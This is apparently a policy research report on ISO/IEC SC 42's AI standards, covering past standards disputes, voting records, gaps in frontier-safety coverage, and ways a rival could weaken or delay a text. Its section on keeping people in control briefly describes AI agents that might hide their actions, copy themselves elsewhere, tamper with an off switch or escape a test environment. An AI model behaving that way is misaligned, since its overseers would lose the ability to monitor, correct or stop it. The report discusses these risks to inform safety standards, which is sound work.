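WAPI would still have been difficult to save, because by ISO's count 11 of its 17 opponents would have had to change sides. But Microsoft stayed in the process and won over enough opponents in a month, while China left without winning over any. An objector, or a sponsor whose proposal is in trouble, has more to gain by negotiating the text than by challenging the result.

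### What carries over to SC 42?

The Simon and Speck case is the best comparison for the Canadian proposal on biological weapons, because it went through an ordinary subcommittee and most members had no expert opinion on the subject. The case suggests that the low-turnout figures for a blocking group are realistic. If 26 of SC 42's 49 P-members abstained on the Canadian proposal, China would need seven allies to block it, rather than the 16 it would need if every member voted.

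Those allies might be hard to find, though. The countries that opposed the NSA did so because they had a serious technical complaint, and some of them were close partners of the United States. China could attract German or Japanese support for an objection on equally good grounds, but might attract very little for one that looked purely political. The same applies to American objections to Chinese proposals.

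Secrecy badly hurt the sponsors in two of these disputes. WAPI's developers kept algorithms secret, and the NSA wouldn't discuss what it knew about attacks on its own ciphers. A frontier safety standard could face the same problem, though with a better reason for secrecy. Publishing the questions that test whether a model can help make a pathogen might help someone make one, and would also let developers train their models to pass. But if the Canadians asked other countries to approve a test whose contents they couldn't see, those countries might suspect that it favoured certain companies or collected information about their models. The standard could avoid some of this by specifying how to design, run and check a test without including the questions.

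The fast-track disputes over WAPI and Office Open XML are a weaker guide to conflict in SC 42. In those disputes, national bodies voted on finished texts, so opponents publicly voted against them. SC 42 normally writes its own drafts, so more of its conflict is likely to be over wording, before any ballot.

The commercial stakes are usually lower in SC 42 as well. Hawke reported that the Wi-Fi dispute involved billions of dollars in licence fees and component sales, and a country that chose one protocol was partly rejecting the other. Most SC 42 documents give guidance or set management requirements that many companies can meet in their own way. An American firm can follow a Chinese-led standard on data quality without buying a Chinese chip. It would also be hard to hide a back door in a management standard, because anyone can read its requirements.

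The Canadian standard would be more contentious than most of SC 42's work, such as its guidance on AI terminology. A threshold that forced a developer to add safeguards before release could cost it months of sales and affect some companies much more than others. Governments might also see the results of dangerous-capability tests as intelligence about a rival's models. The standard would probably attract lobbying like that over 802.11i.

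A frontier standard might also be more vulnerable to delay than 802.11i was. Manufacturers were already selling equipment that used the IEEE protocol, so they could ignore the argument in JTC 1. A dispute in SC 42 would do equally little harm if the leading AI developers had already agreed on a test and were using it. But if they were waiting for SC 42 to write the test, the same 20-month delay could leave several generations of models without one.

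The NSA's success in SC 31 is relevant to SC 42 because many other ISO and IEC committees deal with AI in their own fields. A sponsor that failed in SC 42 could propose a narrower test to another committee, perhaps one on biotechnology or medical devices. It would have to persuade that committee that the work belonged there, and the resulting standard might cover only one industry's use of AI. But opponents would have to find votes in a second committee, with different members and experts.

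These three cases can't show how often such disputes happen. They are well known because they were unusually bitter, and JTC 1 publishes most of its standards without any public fight.

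## Which frontier safety subjects has SC 42 taken up?

SC 42 has begun work on testing generative AI, reducing its risks, keeping people in control of AI systems and reporting incidents. But none of its published documents or known projects appears to require developers to test for dangerous capabilities, or to set a threshold for adding safeguards. China or the United States could try to weaken the existing work, such as the testing method, but nobody has yet proposed a standard with either of those requirements for them to block.

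A complete frontier safety standard would cover at least seven subjects. The table shows SC 42's nearest work on each.

| Subject | Nearest work in SC 42 | Stage | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability tests | 42119-8, benchmarking and red teaming | Approved project | No sign that it names dangerous capabilities |
| Thresholds | None | None | The whole subject |
| Safeguards against misuse | TS 25568, risks of generative AI | Approved project | Guidelines, probably with few or no requirements |
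| Protection of model weights | None | None | Security against theft of a model |
| Loss of control | TS 8200, controllability; 42105, human oversight | 8200 published in 2024; 42105 in development that year | Systems that resist control |
| Incident reporting | Project on reporting AI incidents | Added in the year to September 2025 | Unclear whether it covers severe risks |
| Outside assessment | 42006, auditors; 26582, functional correctness | 42006 published in 2025; first ballot on 26582 closed in April 2026 | Outside tests for severe risks |

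iTeh's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a standards retailer's catalogue page, lists 45 published documents, five more than SC 42 had in September 2025. The scope statements of the 41 newest contain no reference to generative AI, misuse, dangerous capabilities, model weights or incidents. A scope statement is only a summary, so some of the documents may discuss these subjects in passing. But a document is unlikely to set detailed requirements on a subject that its scope leaves out.

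### Testing generative AI

Singapore's project, 42119-8, is the closest SC 42 has come to the Canadian proposal. Enterprise Singapore calls it an international standard, but Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems* gives its full label as "AWI TS 42119-8", where TS stands for technical specification. AWI stands for approved work item, so SC 42 had already agreed to start the project by the April 2026 plenary. Opponents can no longer prevent it from starting, but they could still vote against publishing it.

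The project's main aim is to make test results reproducible and comparable. Two laboratories can test the same model for the same weakness and get different results, because they phrase the questions differently, allow a different number of attempts or disagree about what counts as a failure. A common method would standardize some of these choices. This would also help with frontier safety, because a threshold means little if a developer can get under it by choosing an easier test.

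However, Singapore seems to have had more ordinary uses of AI in mind. The project builds on three Singaporean efforts: a testing toolkit called AI Verify, a starter kit for testing applications based on large language models, and a "sandbox" where organisations try out ways of checking AI systems. Enterprise Singapore expects the work to help companies that deploy AI and the people who use it. Enterprise Singapore doesn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or any other dangerous capability.

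A bank that tests its customer service chatbot wants to know whether the chatbot gives wrong answers or leaks account details. A developer that tests a new model for biological risk has to work out how much the model adds to what a determined person could do without it, which is harder. Red teaming can show that the model will give dangerous instructions, but to find out whether they make a difference, the developer may have to compare people who have the model with similar people who have only a search engine. It may also need to test the model with its safeguards switched off and keep the results secret. The Singaporean method could include all this, but only if national bodies with the right experts ask for it while SC 42 is writing the text.

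The rest of the 42119 series is about testing AI systems in general. SC 42 has already published a technical specification, apparently part of this series, that applies an older set of software testing standards to AI. Under its risk-based approach, testers identify a system's risks and choose their tests accordingly. This works well if the developer lists the right risks, but a developer that left biological weapons off its list might follow the method correctly and never run the test that the Canadians want.

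In September 2025, the joint group on testing also planned an introduction to the series and parts on machine learning systems, knowledge engineering and testing tools. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 had then reserved the number 42119-8 for the testing of systems that keep learning after release, which it expected to reach in five years or more. Seven months later, Singapore's project had that number. A well-prepared sponsor can evidently get a new subject started quickly despite the committee's long-term plans.

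### Managing risks and misuse

SC 42's main document on AI risk is ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on how an organisation can find, assess and treat the risks of its AI systems. It doesn't set requirements, and each organisation can adapt it to its own circumstances. ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives guidance on assessing how a system and its foreseeable applications could affect people and society. A developer could use either document to think carefully about the risk of its system contributing to biological weapons, but it would still decide for itself how much risk is too much.

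The largest gap is that SC 42 has set no threshold of dangerous capability at which a developer should stop and add safeguards. Its early report on trustworthiness surveys threats to AI systems and ways to reduce them, but the report's scope expressly excludes specifying levels of trustworthiness. That made sense for an overview, but later documents haven't filled the gap.

The unfinished specification on generative AI, TS 25568, is the most natural place for safeguards against misuse. These could include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, or checking who is using it. SESEC gives the document two English titles, "Guidelines on addressing risks in generative AI systems" and "Risk mitigation guidelines for generative AI systems". The word "guidelines" is in both titles, so the document will probably recommend safeguards rather than require them. It is unclear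 from the titles whether it covers severe risks or mostly familiar problems such as false answers and leaks of personal data.

China leads this project, so if the first draft is weak on severe misuse, Canada or the United States will have to ask for stronger wording, and the Chinese editors will be defending the text. China might welcome the additions. Its mirror committee named completing 25568 as a priority in July 2025, and a document that other countries found useful would be a success for it. But even with good advice in them, guidelines with no threshold would fall well short of the Canadian standard.

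### Keeping people in control

A loss-of-control standard would deal with AI systems that act against their operators' wishes and are hard to stop. SC 42's controllability specification, TS 8200, covers part of the problem. It sets out a framework with four areas:

- whether a controller can observe what state the system is in, and how the system moves from one state to another;
- how control passes between the system and a person or another system, and what the transfer costs;
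- how to deal with uncertainty during the transfer;
- how to verify and validate that the controls work.

For example, if a self-driving car can't cope with a flooded road, the driver needs to know in time, take over safely and be sure the car is no longer steering. The same needs apply to an AI agent with access to a company's servers. But a frontier developer also has to consider whether the agent might hide what it is doing, copy itself elsewhere or interfere with the off switch. The scope of 8200 doesn't mention systems that work against their controller in this way.

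42105, the human oversight project, extends 8200 and isn't among the published documents iTeh lists. Oversight means that someone watches a system and can step in, which is hard when an agent does more in an hour than a person can read in a week. Useful guidance for frontier models would have to explain how to monitor work at that speed.

Other SC 42 working groups are starting to consider AI agents. WG 4 has two projects on human-machine teaming and wants to identify more involving AI agents within three years. WG 2 planned to start work in the year from autumn 2025 on how agents manage the data they use as context. These subjects are close to oversight, but teaming is mainly about people and machines working well together, and data management may have little to do with safety.

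In the year to September 2025, SC 42 also added a project on assessing resilience. Resilience usually means that a system keeps working, or recovers, after a fault or an attack. Resilience matters for a hospital that relies on AI, but it is less relevant to dangerous capabilities, because a very resilient model can still help someone build a weapon.

Functional safety may offer a better idea. SC 42's published report on it describes using ordinary, non-AI safety functions to protect people from equipment that an AI system controls. For example, a simple cut-off can stop a robot arm regardless of what its software commands. A frontier developer could similarly limit what an agent can reach on a network without relying on the agent to restrict itself. However, the joint group on functional safety is writing for physical equipment, and in September 2025 it had no plans for new projects beyond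 its current series.

### Weights, incidents and outside checks

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, so a frontier standard would probably require strong protection against theft, including by foreign intelligence services. SC 42 has no known project on this. It leaves much of AI security to SC 27, the JTC 1 security committee, with which it has an "enhanced liaison". A sponsor could propose a standard on protecting weights there, but SC 27 is the committee that turned down the NSA's ciphers. Governments may also be reluctant to explain in an international meeting how they would protect weights from each other's intelligence services.

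Incident reporting has better prospects. SC 42 lists it among its new areas of work but does not say what the standard will require. To be useful for frontier safety, the standard would have to cover near misses, such as an agent that gets out of its test environment but does no damage, as well as actual harm. It would also need to specify who receives the reports and how quickly, which governments may prefer to decide themselves.

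The OECD may have proposed the incident project. SC 42 reports that the OECD proposed one of the subcommittee's current projects but doesn't say which, and the OECD already runs a public monitor of AI incidents. If this guess is right, an organisation without a vote put one of the seven subjects on SC 42's programme.

SC 42's work on outside assessment has concentrated on audits and certificates, including 42006, its standard for auditors. A newer proposal, 26582, covers assessing an AI system's functional correctness, or whether it does what it is supposed to do. A model that gave accurate instructions for making a pathogen might pass a test of correctness. Outside assessors of a frontier model would need enough access to find such instructions and the expertise to judge their danger.

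### What 42001 asks of a frontier developer

A frontier developer might offer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence that it is safe. The standard requires an organisation to set up, run and keep improving an AI management system. As with other ISO management standards, this mostly means having policies, assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and checking that the system works. Several frontier developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have also published their own safety frameworks, which differ in detail but have a lot in common.

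| Question | ISO/IEC 42001 | Typical developer's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who does it cover? | Any organisation that provides or uses AI products or services | One company's most capable models |
| Which risks? | Those the organisation identifies | Named severe risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks |
| When must the company act? | When its own risk criteria call for it | When a model reaches a stated capability level |
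| What must it do? | Treat the risk through its own process | Add stated safeguards or delay release |
| Who checks? | Independent auditors, if it wants a certificate | Mostly the company, sometimes with outside testers |
| Who can change the rules? | National bodies, by ballot | The company |

A developer's framework might require it to add filters and protect the weights before releasing any model that helps novices make a pathogen. If the developer's tests show that a new model gives such help, it has to hold the model back until it has added those safeguards.

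If the company followed only 42001, it would have to assess the risk and decide how to respond. It might add the same filters, or it might conclude that the risk was acceptable, record its reasons and release the model. An auditor could object if the company had ignored its own procedure, but 42001 doesn't set a level of biological risk at which the company would have to fail the audit.

The two work better together. If the developer made its framework part of its management system, an auditor could check whether it had run the tests and added the safeguards it promised, which would give outsiders some assurance. But the company would still have written the rules, and it could relax them before the next audit. Under the Canadian standard, the company would no longer set the threshold itself.

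### New proposals in 2026

ISO circulates a monthly list of new work that its committees have proposed. From April to August 2026, these lists show only one new SC 42 proposal going to a ballot, 26741, which is a framework for describing an AI system so that someone can assess it. The vote closed on 16 July, according to ISO (2026). ISO (2026) also lists 26582, the proposal on functional correctness, in April, when voting on it had just ended. Both proposals came from the joint group on conformity assessment, and neither title relates to frontier risks.

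The lists leave out proposals that members have rejected, but a frontier proposal from these five months should still have appeared when its ballot opened. The lists could be missing an earlier or later proposal, or one still at the preliminary stage.

Other committees proposed plenty of AI work in the same period. ISO's May 2026 list includes a proposal on managing the use of AI in space systems, its June list has one on a health coach that uses generative AI, and its August list has one from the blockchain committee on the trustworthiness of agents. None of these is a frontier standard either, but they show that national bodies are willing to propose standards on quite new uses of AI when an industry wants them.

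The most explicit reference to very advanced AI in SC 42's 2025 plan is a "potential AGI related topic" that WG 5 expects to reach in 2030 at the earliest. The plan gives no further details, and since WG 5 works on computational methods, the topic could be about measuring performance rather than safety. WG 3, the trustworthiness group, would be more likely to take on a frontier safety project, but the plan's examples don't include a roadmap for it.

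National bodies recently had an easy opportunity to suggest a frontier safety subject. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) arranged a survey of its members and groups on future standards work, open from 29 June to 21 August. A country could use a suggestion to find out whether others were interested before it wrote a full proposal, though the suggestion itself wouldn't start a project.

### Why are there gaps?

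The simplest explanation is that nobody has proposed the missing standards. SC 42 takes ideas from national bodies, partner organisations, workshops and its own groups, and has been adding new subjects quickly. Singapore got its testing project started, and the OECD got a project started without a vote. A country that wanted a report on capability thresholds could probably have asked for one by now.

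One possible reason no country has is that the people who know how to test for dangerous capabilities see little reason to spend years in standards meetings. They mostly work for frontier developers, specialised testing companies and government institutes. A developer can change its own framework in weeks, and a government that wants binding rules can pass a law. Singapore is unusual in having an AI safety institute and also putting a lot of effort into standards, which may be why it acted first.

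Competition for experts' time probably makes this worse. By September 2025, SC 42 had surveyed national bodies about problems including overlapping calls and "call fatigue". The few specialists in biological risk would also be joining a committee that spends most of its time on other subjects.

The science is also immature. Experts disagree about how much help from a model is dangerous and how well a test predicts what a real attacker could do. A standard that set the wrong threshold could give false reassurance for years. This is a good reason to delay a full international standard, but it doesn't explain why SC 42 hasn't even published a technical report, as it has on other difficult subjects. On the robustness of neural networks, it first published a report on existing methods and later a standard on using formal, mathematical methods to prove robustness.

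Secrecy explains some of the gaps better than others. It is an obstacle to sharing test questions about pathogens or details of how a company guards its weights, but much less of an obstacle to defining a reportable incident or agreeing that a developer must have thresholds and follow them.

SC 42's habit of writing horizontal standards, which are meant for everyone, may matter more. At least 15 of its published documents have scope statements that cover organisations of any type, and often of any size. Such standards have to make sense for a school that buys a tutoring program, but a requirement to test for biological weapons risks would be relevant to perhaps a few dozen companies in the world. Most national bodies have none of those companies among their members.

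SC 42 does make exceptions to this habit, such as its joint groups for health, finance and functional safety. The health group is planning a document on risk management for healthcare software that isn't a medical device. A group for the most capable models would be narrower still, but SC 42 could set one up if enough members wanted it.

Expected opposition is the hardest explanation to test, because a country that drops an idea before proposing it leaves no public record. A sponsor might reasonably fear that China or the United States would object to a threshold that affected its leading companies. Singapore may have chosen a testing method partly because methods are less controversial than limits. It may also simply have proposed what its agencies already knew how to do, and that explanation fits the project's history better.

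The evidence on China's likely attitude is mixed. Its mirror committee set up a group in 2024 to develop AI testing benchmarks and wants to promote Chinese AGI evaluation methods abroad, which suggests an interest in shaping the tests. But SESEC reports a popular view among experts in the committee's trustworthy AI group that the law should set the boundaries, with support from industry self-discipline and cooperation. Someone with that view might accept a common test but object to an international committee setting the threshold. American developers might well make the same objection.

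No public evidence shows that fear of China has kept a frontier proposal out of SC 42. The lack of a sponsor, the state of the science and the committee's general-purpose approach are enough to explain most of the gaps. If Canada did submit its proposal, it might first have difficulty finding four other countries with experts to send.

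## Have proposals been blocked or texts weakened in SC 42?

There appears to be no public case of China blocking or weakening a safety text in SC 42. At the two plenaries of 2024, the recorded objections came from the United Kingdom, the United States and four of their partners, and SC 42 adopted every resolution they objected to. Some proposals became narrower before they went to a ballot, but the documents that would show who asked for the changes are confidential.

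### Who objected in 2024

In its records of the Seoul and Versailles plenaries, SC 42 names any country that objected to a resolution or abstained, and treats all other resolutions as unanimous. It recorded objections or abstentions on only one of the 34 Seoul resolutions, compared with 13 of the 34 from Versailles. Ten of these 14 resolutions drew objections, and four drew only abstentions.

Of the 14, seven launched ballots on new proposals. The table lists all ten proposals that the two plenaries sent to a ballot, including the three that drew no objections or abstentions.

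| Proposal | Editor from | Objected | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance measurement | China and United States | None | None |
| Lightweight AI | South Korea | United States | None |
| Healthcare terminology | OECD | None | None |
| Measuring uncertainty | Germany | None | None |
| Describing machine learning models | China | United Kingdom, United States | Australia, Austria, Brazil, France, Luxembourg, South Korea, Sweden |
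| Removing personal details from data | India | United States | Brazil |
| Assessing reliability | India | Australia, United Kingdom, United States | Brazil, Germany, Luxembourg |
| Template for ethical implications | South Korea | Germany, United Kingdom | Australia, Brazil |
| Human-machine teaming | Japan | None | Brazil |
| Quality of generative AI output | India | Australia, Germany, United Kingdom, United States | Austria, Brazil, Luxembourg, Switzerland |

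The United States objected to all three proposals with Indian editors but to only one of the two with Chinese editors. The other Chinese-edited proposal also had an American co-editor. Rivalry with China therefore explains little about which proposals the United States objected to.

The resolutions don't include reasons for any objection. The United Kingdom also objected to later deadlines for two existing projects, so it may have thought SC 42 was taking on more work than it could finish. Japan objected to a longer timetable for a report on AI in health that a Japanese expert was co-editing. Brazil abstained on all six Versailles proposals, which suggests it had no agreed position rather than separate doubts about each one.

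China neither objected nor abstained at either plenary. This is weak evidence of how it usually behaves, because it was very unlikely to oppose the two proposals with Chinese editors, and there were only eight others. If China objected to one proposal in four on average, it would still have a 10% chance of objecting to none of the other eight.

### What happened in the ballots

A country can say nothing about a proposal at a plenary and then vote against it by correspondence. SC 42 doesn't appear to publish ballot results by country, and no Chinese vote against an SC 42 document seems to be public.

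India's votes are partly public. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Thirty Seventh Meeting of Artificial Intelligence Sectional Committee, LITD 30* (2024) lists 21 positions that India had recently submitted to SC 42: 16 in support, two abstentions and three disapprovals. All three disapprovals were of new proposals: China's on training efficiency, South Korea's on lightweight AI, and the healthcare terminology proposal with an OECD editor. India approved the final draft of the Chinese-led data quality standard, so it wasn't voting against China on principle.

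The Chinese proposal on training efficiency is now an SC 42 project despite India's vote against it. China's framework for describing models passed its ballot over British and American objections and is also in development.

The nearest thing to a blocked proposal is South Korea's specification on lightweight AI. SC 42 launched a "second NP ballot" on it in Seoul. The resolution doesn't give the result of the first ballot, but a sponsor would normally need a second only if the first had failed. By October SC 42 was adjusting the project's scope, so the proposal had evidently been approved despite American and Indian opposition. If opponents did defeat the first ballot, they only delayed the project, which an ally had proposed.

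Another proposal may have been dropped without a vote. In April 2024, SC 42 told its committee manager to send a possible proposal on the governance of human oversight to SC 40, the JTC 1 subcommittee on IT governance, for comment. The proposal does not appear in the October resolutions. SC 40 may have objected, the sponsor may have lost interest, or the proposal may have continued by correspondence.

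The plenary record omits decisions made by correspondence, which is a large gap. For example, TS 25568, the Chinese-led project on the risks of generative AI, is probably the most relevant of China's projects to frontier safety. SC 42 held a separate committee vote on whether to launch the project's proposal ballot. That vote closed on 19 September 2024, less than three weeks before the Versailles plenary. Because it took place outside the plenary, any objections would not appear in the resolutions.

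Resolutions from the plenaries since 2024, including the one in New Delhi in spring 2025, don't seem to be public. The chair's summaries are a poor substitute. In *SC 42 Summary of Plenary Outcomes*, Diab (2024) reported three proposal ballots around the time of the October 2023 plenary. But he described his list as examples of results with an impact outside the committee, so an abandoned proposal would be unlikely to appear there.

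### Proposals that changed before a ballot

Three proposals from 2024 became narrower or softer, at least in their titles, before national bodies voted on them.

India's proposal on reliability is the only one in which a Chinese intervention is on record. At a working group meeting on 16 May, British and Chinese experts suggested changing its title from "Reliability of AI systems" to "Reliability Assessment of AI Systems", and everyone agreed, according to minutes from BIS. The new title is narrower, because a document on assessment needn't set a level of reliability. But it also fitted the Indian editor's plan to estimate reliability from test data and failures over time. Five months later the United Kingdom, but not China, objected to launching the ballot, even though the group had accepted the British expert's suggestion.

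The second, also Indian, came closer to safety. In Seoul, India presented a study called "Guidance for Generative AI Applications". Syed Ahmed, who presented it, told India's mirror committee in May that the study would check whether a model's output was harmful or toxic. He also mentioned measuring hallucinations and resistance to deliberate attacks. By October the study was titled "Guidance on generative AI output data quality", and SC 42 planned to give the work to its data group.

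A division of labour could explain this change. The trustworthiness group was preparing the proposal that became the Chinese-led TS 25568, and two documents on the harms of generative AI would have overlapped. I found no sign in the Indian papers that China asked India to drop the subject. The narrower proposal still received four objections, more than any other proposal that year.

The third was the South Korean template for recording an AI application's ethical implications. Filip (2024), in *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report*, called it "A Template", but the plenary resolution of the same date called it "An Example template". A company can ignore an example more easily than a template, so the added word may have been a concession to critics. It may also have meant little, because the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Thirty Eighth Meeting of Artificial Intelligence Sectional Committee, LITD 30*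 (2024) still used the old title the following week. Germany and the United Kingdom objected despite the added word.

### How to weaken a text without winning a vote

An opponent could weaken the Canadian standard on biological weapons in at least six ways, and the 2026 rules guard against some of them much better than others.

| Method | Effect on the Canadian standard | Main restraint |
|---|---|---|
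| Narrower scope | It covers testing but has no threshold | Two-thirds of P-members voting, if the change counts as significant |
| Weaker verbs | Developers "should" test, rather than "shall" | National bodies can comment; technical changes after the enquiry draft need another ballot |
| Lesser document | It becomes a specification or a report | Two-thirds for a specification, but only a simple majority for a report |
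| Vague definitions | Nobody defines "significant" help to a novice | No specific rule; national bodies can comment and vote |
| Competing project | A second document offers an easier test | The committee's leaders must compare each proposal with existing work |
| Splitting the project | The threshold moves to a later part | Every part must stay within the original scope |

The ISO/IEC clause doesn't define a "significant" technical change, which weakens the two-thirds rule. Canada would certainly argue that changing "shall" to "should" was significant. An opponent could reply that the test was the same and only the strength of the wording had changed. The committee's leaders would probably have to settle the argument, and Canada could appeal.

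SC 42 approved five scope changes in 2024 and called all of them clarifications. Four were unanimous. The fifth, the clearest narrowing, removed training efficiency from the South Korean project on lightweight AI. This benefited the Chinese-led specification on training efficiency, but it settled an overlap and had nothing to do with safety.

The change to the standard on AI system logging is more relevant to safety, because investigators need good logs after an incident. Under the new scope, the standard will describe common logging capabilities and provide requirements and guidance on a "supporting information model". The resolution doesn't give the old scope, so an outsider can't tell whether the committee removed any requirements or only clarified the wording.

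Splitting a project can be equally hard to judge. In Seoul, SC 42 divided its functional safety specification into requirements, guidance and examples, and recorded that the scope had not changed. That is a sensible way to organise a long document. But if SC 42 divided the Canadian standard in the same way, opponents could argue for moving the threshold from the requirements to the guidance, where developers would not have to observe it.

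The best-documented attempt to block a proposal involved competing projects on testing. In 2024 the software engineering subcommittee, SC 7, proposed a document on testing machine learning systems. SC 42 was already working on an overlapping technical specification, and it said unanimously that it would prefer that SC 7's project "not move forward". It wanted SC 7 to contribute anything missing from the existing specification to the joint testing group, and it wanted that group to write SC 7's document if JTC 1 approved the project anyway. This was the most explicit attempt to stop a proposal in the 2024 resolutions. China and the United States both supported it, and the reason given was duplication.

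ISO and IEC allow competing technical specifications if they offer different technical solutions and don't conflict with an existing international standard. China could therefore propose its own test for dangerous capabilities alongside Canada's. If both proposals passed, developers could choose the easier test.

A sponsor can also oppose a weakened draft, which still has to pass the same ballots. If Canada and 12 allies thought a standard without a threshold was worse than none, they could vote down their own project at the enquiry stage. They might get the threshold restored by threatening to do this, but if they carried out the threat, they would be left without an international standard.

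### Why Europe is writing its own standards

The most serious documented complaint about SC 42's texts comes from Europe. In July 2025 Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of the European committee JTC 21, told a forum in Shanghai that ISO/IEC 42001 was not directly suitable for complying with the EU's AI Act. He said its risk model and regulatory focus differed from Europe's, according to SESEC. The difference is probably that the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, while 42001 lets each organisation manage risk by its own criteria.

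JTC 21 is therefore preparing a separate standard on quality management "for EU AI Act regulatory purposes", prEN 18286, which *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) lists beside 42001. Cybersecurity also has an international standard, ISO/IEC 27090, and a planned European counterpart. A provider that meets both will have to work out for itself how their requirements correspond, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026).

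*AI Agents Under EU Law* also notes that no SC 42 standard by itself gives a company a presumption of conformity, under which regulators assume that a company following the standard has met the corresponding legal requirements. A standard has this effect only if the EU cites it in its Official Journal. Even a very strict SC 42 standard would need this citation, so the lack of one doesn't prove that a standard is weak.

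Europe hasn't rejected SC 42's work altogether. JTC 21 can adopt international standards directly. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that SC 42's documents on risk management and robustness match subjects on which the European Commission requested standards. By late 2025 JTC 21 had published 15 standards and had 25 activities under way. The published standards included adopted ISO/IEC texts, according to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025).

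The Europeans also don't seem to object to general-purpose standards as such. *Lost in Vagueness* cites a report in which the Commission's Joint Research Centre called for a small number of requirements that apply across AI systems and sectors, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary.

Part of the mismatch comes from the drafting rules. International and European guidelines both prohibit standards from addressing legal compliance, to avoid creating trade barriers, as *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space* explains. A European delegate who wanted SC 42 to copy a duty from the AI Act would have to justify it on technical grounds and get other countries, with different AI laws or none, to accept it.

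EU countries held five of SC 42's eleven convenor posts in September 2025, and their experts edited many of its documents. SC 42 still produced a management standard that the chair of JTC 21 considers unsuitable for European law. The need for a text that members with different laws could all use was enough to leave out what Europe wanted, without any hostile country weakening the standard.

The Canadian standard could lose its threshold in the same way. Countries might agree on how to test a model but disagree about how much risk to accept, and the easiest compromise would be to let each government set its own limit.

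### Where companies' objections go

SC 42 records objections by country, so a company's opposition appears only as its national body's position. The Indian papers show unusually clearly how this can happen. In May 2024 India's mirror committee decided to disapprove the Chinese proposal on training efficiency and asked three people to write its comments. One worked for Intel, which sells AI chips and had a commercial interest in how developers use them. Another was the committee's chair, an academic. The minutes don't include the comments, which may have been purely technical.

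Companies also supply many of the delegates. At least eight of the 14 delegates India's committee approved for Versailles came from companies, including Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services, Samsung and Intel. Google India, Qualcomm India and Apple India were trying to join the committee in 2024. Several of these firms have foreign parents, so an American or South Korean company can influence India's vote as well as its own country's.

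Industry groups can participate more directly through category A status, which lets them propose work but not vote. In 2024, SC 42 gave this status to MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, and to MedTech Europe, which represents medical technology companies.

*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space* reports a concern that European AI standards may favour large companies over citizens and small businesses. The concern is about JTC 21, but it also applies to SC 42 because standards work takes time and travel, which large companies can afford. A developer that disliked the Canadian threshold would be more likely to send an expert with a list of technical problems than to oppose it publicly.

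### What participants could see

Accounts by participants are useful, but each covers only a small part of the process. The account of the British and Chinese suggestion comes from C. Anantaram, the editor of India's reliability proposal, who gave it to his national committee four days after the meeting. He had no apparent reason to invent it. He could report what the experts said and whether the group agreed, but he couldn't know whether those experts had instructions from home.

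Srinivas Poosarla, another Indian delegate, went to his first SC 42 meetings in person in Seoul. In *Report to BIS LITD30 on SC42 meeting held in April 2024*, he describes joining a session on trustworthiness led by a Swedish editor. He argued that guidance on right and wrong should consider both duties and consequences, and he offered to improve its structure. Most influence on a standard comes from people who turn up, make a suggestion and volunteer to write it. But Poosarla attended only the sessions where he expected to contribute, so we can't learn from his report about disputes in the others.

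David Filip was better placed because, as convenor of the trustworthiness group, he could follow its projects from the first draft. But his closing report to the Versailles plenary was meant to present the group's recommendations, and a convenor has little reason to reveal disputes in such a report. Diab could see more of the committee than anyone except perhaps its manager, but he wrote his public summary to promote the committee's results.

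Hallensleben knew what European law needed and how JTC 21 worked with SC 42. He also led JTC 21, which was writing an alternative to SC 42's standards, so he had an interest in explaining why Europe needed one. His criticism is still credible because JTC 21 has put years of work into its own standards.

### Could China be weakening texts unseen?

SC 42 has records that could show whether proposals were blocked or texts weakened, but the public can't see them. All P-members and O-members receive the comments on each committee draft. If the secretariat then circulates a new draft or moves to the enquiry ballot, it must also show what it did about each comment. After an enquiry ballot, every national body gets a report with the result, the comments and the secretariat's response to each comment. The plenary resolutions cite proposals and outlines by document number, such as "SC 42 N 1917", but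 outsiders can't normally open those documents.

This secrecy is the best reason to suspect that texts are being weakened out of view. A country that wanted to weaken a safety standard would be foolish to object by name at a plenary. It would send a capable expert to the working group to question whether a threshold had enough scientific support and to offer weaker wording that tired colleagues could accept. The threshold's sponsor might even remove it first to avoid the argument. The final resolution would still be unanimous, so China's clean record in 2024 would look the same if this had happened. China has experts in all 11 working groups, so it has the opportunity to do this.

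However, the American secretariat compiles the comments, and dozens of countries receive them, including several that would gladly expose Chinese obstruction. If Chinese experts had repeatedly removed safety requirements, American, British or Japanese participants would have the documents to prove it. They are not supposed to discuss meetings in public, but SC 27 delegates were under the same restriction and still told Reuters why they distrusted the NSA. Critics of China had another outlet in Exovera's study for the US Congress, but the complaint it reported was that Chinese participants submitted too many weak proposals, not that they blocked other countries' work. That study dates from 2022, though, before SC 42 had done much on generative AI.

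The reply is convincing for large or repeated changes, because it would be hard to remove a threshold from a prominent safety standard without anyone telling a journalist, a legislator or a friendly academic. It is much less convincing for small changes to the test conditions. We can infer very little from the absence of a public case about whether China has made such changes, or whether the United States or companies, which could also make them, have done so.

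It also gives little evidence of how China would treat the Canadian standard, because no SC 42 draft has ever included a threshold for dangerous capabilities that anyone could remove. TS 25568 and Singapore's testing project will give better evidence. National bodies could compare the first drafts with the published texts and trace each lost requirement to a comment and the country that submitted it.

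## Why do SC 42 standards take years, and can a rival make them slower?

SC 42's standards have typically taken more than three and a half years, and most of that time went to drafting and answering comments. In its records, the committee attributes the delays to overloaded volunteers, difficult editing and coordination with Europe, and never mentions rivalry. But with just one partner, either China or the United States could add about a year to a project, and under the 2026 rules that delay could be enough to get it cancelled.

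### How long the documents took

The table covers 16 documents. For all except 42001, the start is the month when SC 42 agreed to launch the ballot on the proposal. ISO/IEC JTC 1 records these decisions for each plenary. Some publication months come from IEC announcements and may be a month late.

| Document | Subject | Start | Published | Months | Led by China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8183 | Data life cycle | Oct 2021 | Jul 2023 | 21 | No |
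| 42006 | Bodies that audit AI management | Oct 2022 | Jul 2025 | 33 | No |
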